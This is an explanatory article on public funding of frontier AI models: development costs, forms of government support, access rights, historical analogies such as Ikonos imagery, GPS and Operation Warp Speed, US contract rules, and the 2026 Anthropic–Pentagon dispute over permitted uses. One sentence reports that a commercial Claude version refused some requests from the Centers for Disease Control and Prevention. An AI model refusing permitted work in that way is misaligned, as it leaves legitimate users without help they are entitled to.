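# Public funding of frontier AI models and access to their most capable versions

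## Who pays for frontier models and what public money can buy

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability developers have reached so far. A handful of companies build the strongest ones, mostly with private money, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google. Governments take part as customers, as owners of supercomputers, as shareholders through state investment funds and, in some countries, as builders of their own models. How much a government pays does not determine the access it gets. It can help pay for a model that everyone may then download, or pay far more and get only an ordinary customer account. It can also obtain access without paying for development, as the US government did in 2026 by executive order.

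### What a frontier model costs

The best-known part of the bill is the final training run, which turns a finished design into a model with a name. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process text, images and code and adjust the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The price follows from arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, worked out how many chip-hours a run takes and multiplied them by the hourly rent of a chip:

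cost = calculations ÷ (peak calculations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in the main phase of training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A hypothetical run of 10²⁵ calculations, on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ a second and reach a quarter of that speed, would take about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $22 million.

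Companies at the frontier pay much more. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models, a tenth of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research computing that year. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic training data, ideas that researchers tested and dropped, and models that the company never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, final runs took up 22.6 per cent of research computing (MiniMax) and 12.3 per cent (Z.ai). The estimates have wide margins of error, but all three companies spent most of the money on work other than final runs.

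The total cost of developing a model can grow even as the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's study, judged that OpenAI used less computing in the final training of GPT-5 than in that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more in developing it overall, including experiments. A government that offers to "pay for the training run" is therefore covering a small part of the work. It might hope to save money by following others, since a developer that already knows which ideas succeed can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu found inconclusive evidence of this saving in their figures. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai did not.

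Staff are the next cost. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reported wages of over $100,000 per employee per month, or over $1.2 million per year. Another cost is the computing needed to serve users, which engineers call inference. Every answer takes chip time, so this cost rises with use and continues for as long as the model is on sale. Epoch AI estimated that research and serving users each took roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

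Epoch AI estimated that in the same year Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing, $2.7 billion on serving users, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. The two computing figures total $6.8 billion, somewhat less than Anthropic's own figure of $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*.

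Anthropic spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported from the company's filing for its stock-market listing in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Computing and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion and a charge for matching employees' charitable donations for $2 billion, which leaves less than $6 billion for staff and all other costs. Computing had cost the company $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compared that growth with a threefold yearly rise at OpenAI.

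Research still accounts for most of Anthropic's spending. R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that the company spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Total operating expenses in those six months were about $17 billion. In company accounts, research and development normally includes researchers' pay as well as their computing.

### Who pays now

Customers now pay most of Anthropic's operating expenses. In 2025 the company's revenue covered about 36% of them, and investors' money covered the rest. Revenue covered about 96% in the first nine months of 2026, when it reached $33.2 billion against an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra. Nearly four-fifths of that revenue came from usage charges and the rest from subscriptions. In 2025 OpenAI depended more on investors than Anthropic did in 2026,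 with $13.07 billion of revenue against $34 billion of costs, according to accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

Investors now pay mainly for growth. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, in a round led by four investment firms. Some public money has already reached the company through such rounds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, was one of two leaders of a $30 billion round in February, and the Qatar Investment Authority joined a round in September 2025.

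Cloud companies both invest in AI developers and sell them computing. Amazon committed a further $25 billion of equity to Anthropic in April 2026, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and also sells it computing. Google is another investor in Anthropic, which has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, a large shareholder. Some of the money these companies invest therefore returns to them as payment for chips and electricity.

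Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, but neither has gained exclusive use of Claude, which is sold through both companies' clouds and Microsoft's. This is relevant to any government with a few billion to offer.

The largest sums are still to be paid. Rijo put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of seven large contracts worth $630 billion, 70 per cent by value are non-cancellable, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, so the company must pay whether or not it has customers for the capacity. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, while signed customer contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic also had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it was in no immediate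 difficulty. But the figures suggest that a developer in this position needs assured demand over many years more than help with one training run, which affects the kinds of public money it would value.

### The forms public money can take

Most of the ways a government can fund a frontier model fall into eight forms. They differ in what the government provides and in who bears the loss if the model turns out badly.

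| Form | What the government does | Who loses if the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays for agreed work and does not ask for the money back | The government |
| Compute in kind | Gives computing time on public machines instead of money | The government loses the machine time, the developer its staff costs |
| Prize | Pays whoever meets a published target | The developers, who finance their own attempts |
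| Purchase contract | Buys use of a model that already exists | The developer, which built the model before the sale |
| Advance purchase | Signs a contract to buy a model before it exists | The government, for any sum it paid before delivery; otherwise the developer |
| Loan or guarantee | Lends money, or promises to repay a lender if the developer cannot | The government, if the developer cannot repay |
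| Shares | Buys part of the company | All shareholders, in proportion to their holdings |
| Public laboratory | Employs the researchers and owns or rents the machines | The government |

Advance purchases and guarantees come closest to meeting the need for assured demand. A developer can show a lender a signed five-year contract with a ministry and borrow against it to build a data centre. By contrast, a prize requires the developer to raise all the money first. That may suit a narrow technical problem, but it is unlikely to suit a product that costs billions to develop before anyone can judge the result.

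Governments can support a model by providing computing time, as France did for the well-known language model BLOOM. More than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations built BLOOM in the BigScience Workshop, and the French government gave them subsidised time on its Jean Zay supercomputer (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025). The group published the weights, so France's contribution gave the French state no better access to the model than other users had. The size of the public machine limits how much support a government can give this way, and computing time does not cover salaries.

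A state fund could own billions of dollars' worth of shares in a company structured like Anthropic, and earn a return if the company prospers, but still lose every vote. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. One class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, normally carries no vote.

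A public laboratory gives the government the most control, but the government pays the full cost. At Anthropic's rate of pay, $1 billion would employ about 830 people for a year, with nothing left to rent chips. Public laboratories have so far worked on a smaller scale.

Official totals often add these forms together. In *From frameworks to factories*, Warso and Keseru (2026) tried to trace the European Union's spending on AI, including its €200 billion investment target of February 2025. They found that headline figures frequently mix political targets, private pledges and legally binding commitments. A government that has "mobilised" a billion euros may have spent the money, guaranteed a loan that has cost it nothing so far, or counted what companies said they would invest. Its claim on the resulting models would differ in each case.

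### The rights a funder can ask for

What the government may do with the model depends on what the agreement says about access. The possible rights, in rough order from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. Evaluation access is permission to test a model, for example to find out whether it can help someone to attack a computer network. The testers may not use it for their agency's own work.
2. Ordinary use puts the government on the same footing as other customers. It gets the model when they do, and the developer can usually change the price or withdraw the model under its standard terms.
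3. Priority use puts the government ahead of other customers. It may start some weeks earlier, or have reserved capacity when chips are scarce, but nobody is shut out for good.
4. Exclusive use is a period in which the funder may use the model and other outside customers may not. The developer's own staff normally keep their access, and unless the contract covers close relatives of the model, the developer could sell a slightly different version to everyone else.
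5. Possession of the model weights lets the government run the model on its own machines, without the developer. It can retrain the model or remove safeguards, and the developer cannot switch it off. The government then needs chips, engineers and good security, because a thief who copies the files has the model too.
6. Open release gives the weights to everybody. The developer cannot take them back.

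The order reflects how much the developer gives up, which is not always how much the funder gains. Open release gives a government a model that nobody can withdraw, but it also gives that model to the government's rivals. A military agency might well prefer a few months of exclusive use, while a science ministry that wants every university to build on the model would choose open release. The later rights also don't always include the earlier ones. A government can hold a copy of the weights while the developer sells the same model to anyone, and it can have exclusive use through the developer's servers without holding the weights.

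Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend on a developer that investors value at $500 billion. It could buy 0.2 per cent of the shares, which may rise in value but give it no more right to use the developer's models than any other shareholder has. Or it could buy a year of use. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and Sacra gives the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 as $50 per million tokens of output. At that price, $1 billion buys 20 trillion output tokens, ignoring the separate charge for input. After the year, the government owns no part of the company and loses access unless it pays again.

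The government could also give the same $1 billion as a grant on condition that the developer publishes the weights, or use it to buy shares with a side agreement on testing. Some forms of funding include certain rights, since a purchase contract must allow some kind of use and a public laboratory holds the weights of the models it trains. Otherwise the government has to negotiate each right, and the size of its contribution affects its chances. For a developer that spends at Anthropic's rate, $1 billion covers a little over nine days of computing. A small company that could not train its next model without the money would have much more reason to agree.

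### What "the most capable version" means

If the government obtains a right to use "the most capable version" of a developer's AI, that phrase could refer to more than one system. A developer may have three at the same time: an unreleased model that its staff are still testing or already using in their own research, a restricted tier open only to approved customers, and a public tier that everyone else can buy.

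An unreleased model may have greater underlying ability than any model on sale, while a restricted model may differ from the public version only in which tasks its safeguards allow. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, for instance, were the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos. Two such versions would probably perform similarly on ordinary programming tasks. But only the restricted version can help with tasks that the public safeguards block, so it is the more capable of the two for a security agency, whatever their scores on general tests.

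Which models a funder can use therefore depends on the wording of the contract. "The latest commercially available model" probably means the public tier. "Any model offered to any customer" also covers the restricted tier. Only something like "any model the developer has trained" covers unreleased models, and it also includes failed experiments that nobody would want. A right to the best model on the day of signing may be a right to an outdated one a year later. The amount of computing also matters, because many models give better answers when they can work longer on a question. A strict limit on use could leave the funder with worse results than the developer's own staff get from the same weights.

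In its broadest sense, "most capable version" means the strongest system a developer has at a given time, including systems that no one outside the company may use and versions with fewer safeguards. A funder that wants access to that system also needs a way to learn that it exists, which an ordinary customer contract does not provide.

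## Earlier cases: satellite images, GPS and vaccines

The US government has obtained exclusive, better or earlier use of new technologies before. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to a commercial satellite's pictures of Afghanistan. For most of the 1990s its armed forces got more accurate positions from the Global Positioning System (GPS) than civilians did. In 2020 it ordered 100 million doses of each of two coronavirus vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Only the satellite deal shut other customers out completely, though it cost about $2 million a month while GPS cost about $10 billion to build.

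### Ikonos: sole use of a satellite's pictures

Ikonos was a commercial satellite whose pictures showed objects about a metre across. Space Imaging, a Colorado company, launched it in 1999 without government money, according to *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001), a report from the press-freedom group RCFP. Newspapers and broadcasters could buy its pictures for $500 each.

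They lost that option for the war zone on 7 October 2001, the first day of American air strikes on Afghanistan, when Space Imaging's contract with the Pentagon's mapping agency took effect. Aviation Week's *Shutter Control* reported that the agency paid $1,912,500 a month for exclusive rights. *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*, an article from the military-communications association AFCEA, also puts the contract at over $1.9 million and gives the other terms. Space Imaging could not sell or show the pictures to anyone else, including those it had taken of the region since 11 September. The agency paid a further $20 per square kilometre for the pictures it ordered.

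Other customers paid up to $200 per square kilometre (Lumpkin, 2001, *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*), so the agency also got a large discount. Space Imaging's chief executive told AFCEA that the two sides had begun discussing discounts and priority in August, before the attacks. UPI (2001) reported that the agency had to order at least 10,000 square kilometres, which would cost $200,000. If that came on top of the monthly fee, the agency spent at least $2.1 million a month.

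The contract ran for 30 days, and the agency extended it for another 30 in November, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Commercial Remote Sensing by Satellite*. UPI reported that the public would not see the pictures until at least 5 January 2002. But Mark Brender, a Space Imaging executive, later spoke of three months of exclusivity in an interview for LaFleur's *Government, media focus on commercial satellite images* (2003). The fee therefore came to $3.8 million for two months, or $5.7 million if the agency paid for a third. Afterwards the company put the pictures on sale to everyone. The delay mattered little to historians, but reporters covering the bombing and aid workers looking for refugees needed the pictures at once.

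They could not order new pictures either, because the agency had bought all of the satellite's time over the area. News organisations lost a way to check what the military told them. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* gives an example from the first days of the war, when television channels showed Pentagon video of a strike on what looked like military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at the research group GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos picture from 18 months earlier that showed the same aircraft in exactly the same places. He concluded that they were three derelict cargo planes.

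The government could have restricted the pictures without paying. A 1994 presidential directive lets the commerce secretary limit what American-licensed satellites photograph and distribute when national security requires it, a power known as shutter control. But an association of broadcast news directors had promised to sue the first time the government used it. The association regarded such an order as "prior restraint", a ban imposed before publication, which the Supreme Court has almost always found unconstitutional. Buying the pictures gave the news organisations no order to challenge. It also kept the company in business, whereas shutter control could have severely harmed it financially, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out.

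The agency also had military reasons. Its own satellites took sharper pictures but could not always be over Afghanistan, and it could share unclassified commercial pictures with allies. *Their Spy in the Sky*, an article in The Nation, quotes an unnamed spokesman as saying that censorship was not the main purpose but "an additional benefit".

Reporters Without Borders called the contract "disguised censorship". The Guardian reported that the agency had decided on the purchase on 10 October and then backdated it. By then, news organisations had tried to buy pictures of Daruta, where air strikes had reportedly killed many civilians. The chief executive's account of talks since August suggests the contract had a more ordinary origin, but the agency could have discussed a discount in general terms first and decided on exclusivity later, in a hurry.

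The contract allowed the agency to share pictures with aid groups, and several were asking for them, but they had no agreement when The Nation went to press. Ken Bacon, the president of Refugees International, told the magazine that the United Nations had reported 229 pockets of displaced people in Afghanistan and that his organisation did not know where they were.

During those few months, buyers had few other sources. France forbade the satellite company Spot Image to sell its pictures of Afghanistan to anyone else, according to FlightGlobal. An Israeli-led company still sold pictures, but they were coarser and about two weeks old. On 18 October 2001, a second American company launched QuickBird, a satellite with a sharper camera than Ikonos. By the Iraq war of 2003, several other countries had high-resolution satellites, and the US government made no exclusive contract. Brender told LaFleur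 that buying all the pictures would have been difficult. The American network CBS broadcast pictures of bomb damage in Baghdad within hours.

### GPS: a better signal for the armed forces

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite radio signals. The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion developing the system, according to *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995). The department gave its own forces an encrypted signal and everyone else an open one. Until May 2000, it also deliberately added errors to the open signal by making the satellites' clocks appear to run unevenly and sending slightly false data about their orbits. The military called this Selective Availability.

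The department therefore had more accurate GPS than civilians did, but not exclusive use of it. Civilians could expect a position within 100 metres of the true one, so a car's navigation system could be a block or two out. The armed forces could expect one within 21 metres. Because the government owned the satellites, it could set the size of the error without needing a contract.

Civilian users soon got round the limit with a technique called differential GPS. An operator places a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. The receiver compares the satellite signals with what they should be at that point, and a transmitter broadcasts the difference. Nearby receivers pick up almost the same errors, so they can use the broadcast to correct for them. Pace and colleagues put the corrected accuracy at 5 to 10 metres or less. *The Global Positioning System* (National Research Council, 1995), an expert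 committee's study, found that some services came close to one metre, which was better than the military signal without corrections.

Selective Availability made these services more expensive to run because the added error kept changing and the stations had to send new corrections often. The National Research Council calculated that, without Selective Availability, an error of 20 centimetres would take about 22 minutes to build up. This assumes a satellite clock with a stability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, which produces a distance error that grows at that rate multiplied by the speed of light, or 0.00015 metres per second.

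The US government was adding the errors, but it also owned much of the equipment that corrected them. The Coast Guard ran a correction network for ships, and the Federal Aviation Administration was preparing one for aircraft. By 2000, 34 countries had networks of radio beacons that broadcast corrections, according to the US government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. Russia was also completing GLONASS, a rival system with no deliberate errors.

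The Department of Defense still thought the errors were useful. Its officials argued that an enemy would probably use the open signal without corrections, because correcting it took more skill and American forces could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council's committee disagreed, arguing that an enemy could install a small station in less than an hour and broadcast in short, weak bursts that would be hard to locate. The committee called Selective Availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail" and recommended jamming the open signal in the war zone instead. Pace and colleagues were more cautious and wanted the United States to delay broadcasting accuracy corrections over wide areas until it had military countermeasures or diplomatic agreements to prevent misuse.

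In 1996 President Clinton committed the government to ending Selective Availability by 2006. It ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, after tests had convinced the military that it could block GPS in one region while leaving it on elsewhere. Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, said in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) that this ability was the only condition for ending it. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) also cited the benefits for transport safety, science and commerce. Officials denied that competition from foreign systems had influenced the decision, although the National Research Council had argued that ending Selective Availability might discourage other countries from building their own systems.

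The change was little more than a software fix. It cut the expected civilian error from 100 metres to 20, and often lower in practice, without new receivers. The armed forces kept their encrypted signal. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the ability to add the errors, according to its history of the policy, *Selective Availability*.

### Operation Warp Speed: development money and advance orders

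In 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed to get coronavirus vaccines developed and manufactured quickly. It funded the development of Moderna's vaccine and then ordered doses. Pfizer, which worked with the German company BioNTech, received only an order for doses. The information on funding comes from the Department of Health and Human Services' *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* and two Congressional Research Service summaries for Congress, one from 2020 and the other titled *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021).

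| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| Development money | $955 million ($483 million in April 2020, $472 million in July) | None |
| First order | Up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses (August 2020) | Up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses (July 2020) |
| Price per dose in the first order | $15 | $19.50 |
| Total US orders by March 2021 | 300 million doses | 300 million doses |

Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, told WGCU News (2021) that Pfizer chose to take the financial risk itself and wanted no money in advance, provided that it had a buyer if the vaccine worked. Pfizer had to deliver the doses only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The government would have lost the money it gave Moderna for development if that company's vaccine had failed. However, $300 million of the $1.5 billion in Moderna's purchase contract depended on approval, according to FDAnews' *Moderna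 Lands $1.5 Billion Vaccine Contract From Operation Warp Speed*.

Moderna's lower price per dose leaves out the government's development funding. With that included, the government had committed $4.1 billion to the company by December 2020 for 200 million doses, or about $20 a dose, almost the same as it was paying Pfizer. By paying for development, it had taken on more of the risk without getting a clearly cheaper vaccine. It may have got one sooner, since Moderna was a much smaller company than Pfizer, but nobody can know how fast Moderna would have moved without the money.

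Both first orders reserved the same number of doses, so later supply depended on whether the government ordered more in time. Its Moderna contract included an option on a further 400 million doses, and on 11 December 2020 the government ordered 100 million more, for delivery by the end of June 2021. It reportedly turned down Pfizer's offer of more doses, though the White House denied this. Pfizer made agreements with other countries, and further doses for the United States might have had to wait until June or July, according to FDAnews' *EU and Japan Set to Receive More Pfizer Vaccines Than U.S*. Time reported that December that the United States ranked 32nd in doses reserved per person, behind Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union's members.

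In addition to its contracts, the government gave vaccine orders priority under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A supplier must fill a priority-rated order before its other business, and so must that supplier's own suppliers, according to *COVID-19* (2021) by the law firm WilmerHale. DVIDS, a US military news service, published a list of companies with priority ratings that included Moderna and Pfizer. In February 2021 the government used ratings to get filling pumps and filtration equipment for Pfizer.

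American factories expanded Covid-19 vaccine production quickly. In February 2021 the United States became the first economy outside China to produce 100 million doses, according to the trade economist Bown (2022). A news story on RallyPoint reported that all of Moderna's early American output went to the US government.

Other countries complained that American priority slowed their own production. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, publicly asked President Biden to lift an "embargo" on raw materials. President Macron of France made a similar appeal a few weeks later. Bown and Bollyky (2021) thought that the priority orders had contributed to a belief that the United States was using the law to stop exports. A priority order does not ban exports, but a company that can make only so many filters, and must supply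 American factories first, may have none left for India. Bown also examined other possible causes of the shortages, including price limits in the American contracts and the rush to open vaccine plants worldwide. An earlier version of his study, *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, noted that plants in the European Union and India soon overtook American output.

The American advantage lasted only until the country's own needs were met. An executive order of December 2020 gave Americans first priority and told the government to help other countries once there were enough doses at home, according to FDAnews. Moderna began exporting doses from its American factories in 2021. Although it had received nearly $1 billion of public money for development, the company did not make its manufacturing method available to other manufacturers. *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*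 recounts that it refused to share its technology with a centre in South Africa that was trying to produce such vaccines for poorer countries.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A vaccine dose can protect only one person, but a developer can give the government a copy of a model's weights at very little cost and without taking anything from its other customers. GPS is closer to AI than vaccines are, since the satellites cost the same to run however many people receive the signal.

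Using a model is different, because every answer takes time on scarce chips. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for running a new model and the government reserves 10,000 of them. Other customers lose a tenth of the capacity, much as foreign vaccine makers lost some of their filters. Under an exclusive contract, they would lose the model altogether, and the developer would have to use the other 90,000 chips for something else, such as running older models. If the government only needs enough computing for its own work, priority access is sufficient. It needs exclusivity only if it wants to keep the model from others, as the mapping agency did with the pictures of Afghanistan.

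The mapping agency could do that cheaply because it bought exclusivity for only one region. Space Imaging went on selling pictures of the rest of the world and could sell the Afghan ones later. It was also in a weak position to refuse, since no owner of a commercial imaging satellite was making a profit at the time. A general-purpose model is harder to divide up, because the same weights can write software, translate documents and look for security flaws. A developer could reserve one kind of work for the government by blocking it for everyone else, much as Anthropic did for the approved users of Mythos 5.1. Such a contract would be closer to the Ikonos purchase than a ban on all sales would be, and the developer would lose much less.

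Customers left with a weaker model can give it more computing time, connect it to other software or check its work by hand, but they are less able to make up the difference than users of differential GPS were. Each GPS correction station was at a known position, so it could measure the error and remove it. When a weaker model fails to find a flaw in a program, its user usually has no correct answer to compare with. For most customers, a rival model would be a better way round the restriction, just as GLONASS gave GPS users an alternative.

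Access to a model is easier to restrict than access to GPS, at least while the developer keeps the weights private. The open GPS signal reached every receiver, including those used by hostile forces, and the military could block it only by region. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse individual customers, although an approved customer might still share the model's outputs with others.

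Competition is a more serious limit. The Congressional Research Service warned in January 2002 that exclusive contracts for satellite pictures would become less effective as other countries launched satellites. The same applies to AI if a rival can match a new model within months. A government would then need a contract with every developer of a comparable model, including foreign companies that might refuse to sign, and it could not recall open weights that people had already downloaded. France helped protect the American purchase in 2001 by keeping Spot Image's pictures off the market, but a government cannot count on other governments to do the same.

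AI developers also differ from the earlier sellers in that they can use what they have sold. Space Imaging had little use for pictures of Kandahar, and Pfizer did not need the government's doses to design its next vaccine. An AI developer can use its newest model in research for the next one, so the government's exclusive model could be out of date before the contract ended. The government had an option on more doses of the same vaccine from Moderna, but it would need an option on the next model from an AI developer.

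## US government contracts and the Genesis Mission

When the US government pays for research or software, it normally gets the right to use the result but not to keep it from others. An agency that wants exclusive or early use of an AI model has to negotiate for it. The Pentagon made agreements with four AI developers in 2025, apparently without securing exclusive or early use. In 2026 it had a dispute with one of them, Anthropic, over how it could use the company's models. In the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, companies are giving the government tools and computing time.

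### Rights in inventions

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal research money. In return, the government receives a free, irrevocable and non-exclusive licence. The government can use the invention or have a contractor use it on its behalf, while the owner can still sell it or license it to others. The Act first applied to small businesses and non-profit organisations, and President Reagan extended the policy to large companies.

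The funding agency also keeps "march-in rights", which let it make the owner license the invention to another company on reasonable terms. It can do this if the owner does too little to bring the invention into use, fails to meet federal requirements for public use, or breaks a commitment to manufacture in the United States, or if the public has unmet health or safety needs. No agency used these rights in the Act's first forty years, although campaigners repeatedly petitioned the National Institutes of Health to use them for expensive drugs. They would not help an agency that wanted exclusive use of a model, because they let more companies use an invention.

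The Act covers only patentable inventions. A new training method might qualify, but a set of model weights probably would not. A licence to the method would let an agency use it to train its own model, but the agency would still need the chips, data and staff.

### Rights in software

Defence contracts have separate rules for software, under which the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development. The standard clause, *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025), sets the first three levels of rights in this table. The clause does not cover software on general sale.

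| Who paid, or how the software is sold | Name of the right | What the Pentagon may do with its copy |
|---|---|---|
| The government paid for everything | Unlimited rights | Use, change or publish it for any purpose, and let anyone else do so |
| The government and the developer both paid | Government purpose rights | Use, change and share it for government work; after five years, or another agreed period, the rights become unlimited |
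| The developer paid for everything | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, keep back-up copies and make some changes |
| The developer sells it to the public | Commercial licence | Whatever the developer's usual licence allows |

"Government purposes" include competitive procurement. The Pentagon could therefore give a jointly funded program to the developer's rival and pay the rival to improve it for the armed forces. The rival could not sell it to the public during the five years. That period starts when the Pentagon and the developer sign their contract, not when the developer finishes the work.

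Restricted rights would be awkward for a large AI model because they allow only one processor to access the program unless the contract permits more, and a frontier model runs on many chips at once.

The Pentagon also needs a copy of the software before it can use any of these rights. The clauses do not require a contractor to deliver one, according to *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, a short Department of Defense guide for officials. Each contract has to list what the contractor must deliver. If officials are unsure what they will need, the department suggests that they agree on a price for an option to order it later.

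### Example: a model with 30 per cent public funding

Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop. A defence agency pays $150 million under a contract signed in January 2027, and investors pay the other $350 million. The developer finishes the model in January 2029.

If the weights count as one jointly funded piece of software, the Pentagon has government purpose rights until January 2032 and unlimited rights after that. It would have the same rights whether it had paid 3 per cent or 90 per cent of the cost. The developer has three years of sales before the Pentagon may publish the weights or let a competitor sell the model. Newer models will probably have overtaken it by then, so the developer loses little.

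The developer could also divide up the work. The rules apply to the smallest part of a program that can practically be separated. If the agency's $150 million pays only for software that connects the model to military databases, the Pentagon gets unlimited rights in that software but only restricted rights in the model.

Most frontier models, however, would probably count as commercial software. The definition includes software for non-governmental use that the developer has not yet sold but will put on sale in time for delivery under the contract. A model planned for public launch by January 2029 would qualify. The Pentagon would then get the usual customer licence, and its 30 per cent would give it no further rights in the model unless it had negotiated them. If the publicly funded work also produced a patentable invention, the government would normally have its free Bayh-Dole licence to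 it. The government would not have exclusive use of the model in any of these cases.

### Do the rules cover model weights?

The example assumes that weights are legally software, which is uncertain. The defence rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) count programs and the material needed to reproduce them as software but exclude databases. Weights are a file of numbers, like a database, but the program cannot produce an answer without them.

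If weights are not software, they may be "technical data". CustomsMobile's *Rights in Technical Data* (2023), a copy of the relevant clause, defines technical data as recorded information "of a scientific or technical nature". The government's rights in technical data also depend on who paid. Its minimum rights differ between software and data, so the classification would matter most for a model financed entirely by investors.

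No court or regulator appears to have settled who owns fine-tuned weights (weights that a developer has adjusted by further training, often for one customer). An article in the National Law Review includes the issue in a list of questions for defence contractors and notes that the rules predate this kind of product. A careful agency would name the weights in the contract and state what it may do with them.

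The government might also ask for the training data. The lawyers Evans and Conroy argue that rights in a good dataset could let the government build a capable model even without seeing the source code of the developer's model. The cost of computing would still be a serious obstacle to building a frontier model.

### Agreements with negotiated terms

Congress also lets the Pentagon use "other transaction" agreements, which are neither ordinary procurement contracts nor grants. The Bayh-Dole Act and the standard software clauses do not apply to them, so the two sides negotiate their rights in each agreement. Congress wanted to attract companies that avoid defence work because of the rules that usually come with it. The Pentagon can use such an agreement for a prototype if, for example, a company that does little traditional defence work plays a significant part, or if private parties pay at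 least a third of the cost. The Pentagon can then order production without another competition if it chose the developer by competition and the prototype succeeded.

In the example, the investors' 70 per cent would meet the cost-sharing condition. The agency could then ask for a copy of the weights, three months of exclusive use or an option on the developer's next model. The developer could instead insist on its normal commercial terms. The agency would have some bargaining power because it would be providing $150 million of the $500 million budget.

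### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's was announced in June and the others in July. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were prototype other transaction agreements, and Google's and xAI's probably were too.

The ceiling was the most the Pentagon might spend, and the department initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. The agreements paid for the use of existing AI in the department. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for combat and administration. Anthropic's two-year agreement covered integrating AI across the department, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the later dispute. Public descriptions of the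 four agreements do not mention exclusive or priority use, but the full texts are not public. All four companies continued to sell their models to other customers.

The Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security customers that the public could not use. Claude Gov had looser terms of use and less monitoring than the commercial version, and defence users could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. By contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found in 2025 that the commercial version refused some of its requests. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms since March 2025, so the $200 million agreement cannot have been what first gave it access.

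### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon still prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. Only the contract restricted these uses, because once a model was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the former, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful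 military decisions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would exclude it as a "supply chain risk". Or the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law that had given vaccine orders priority in 2020, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied national security depended on it.

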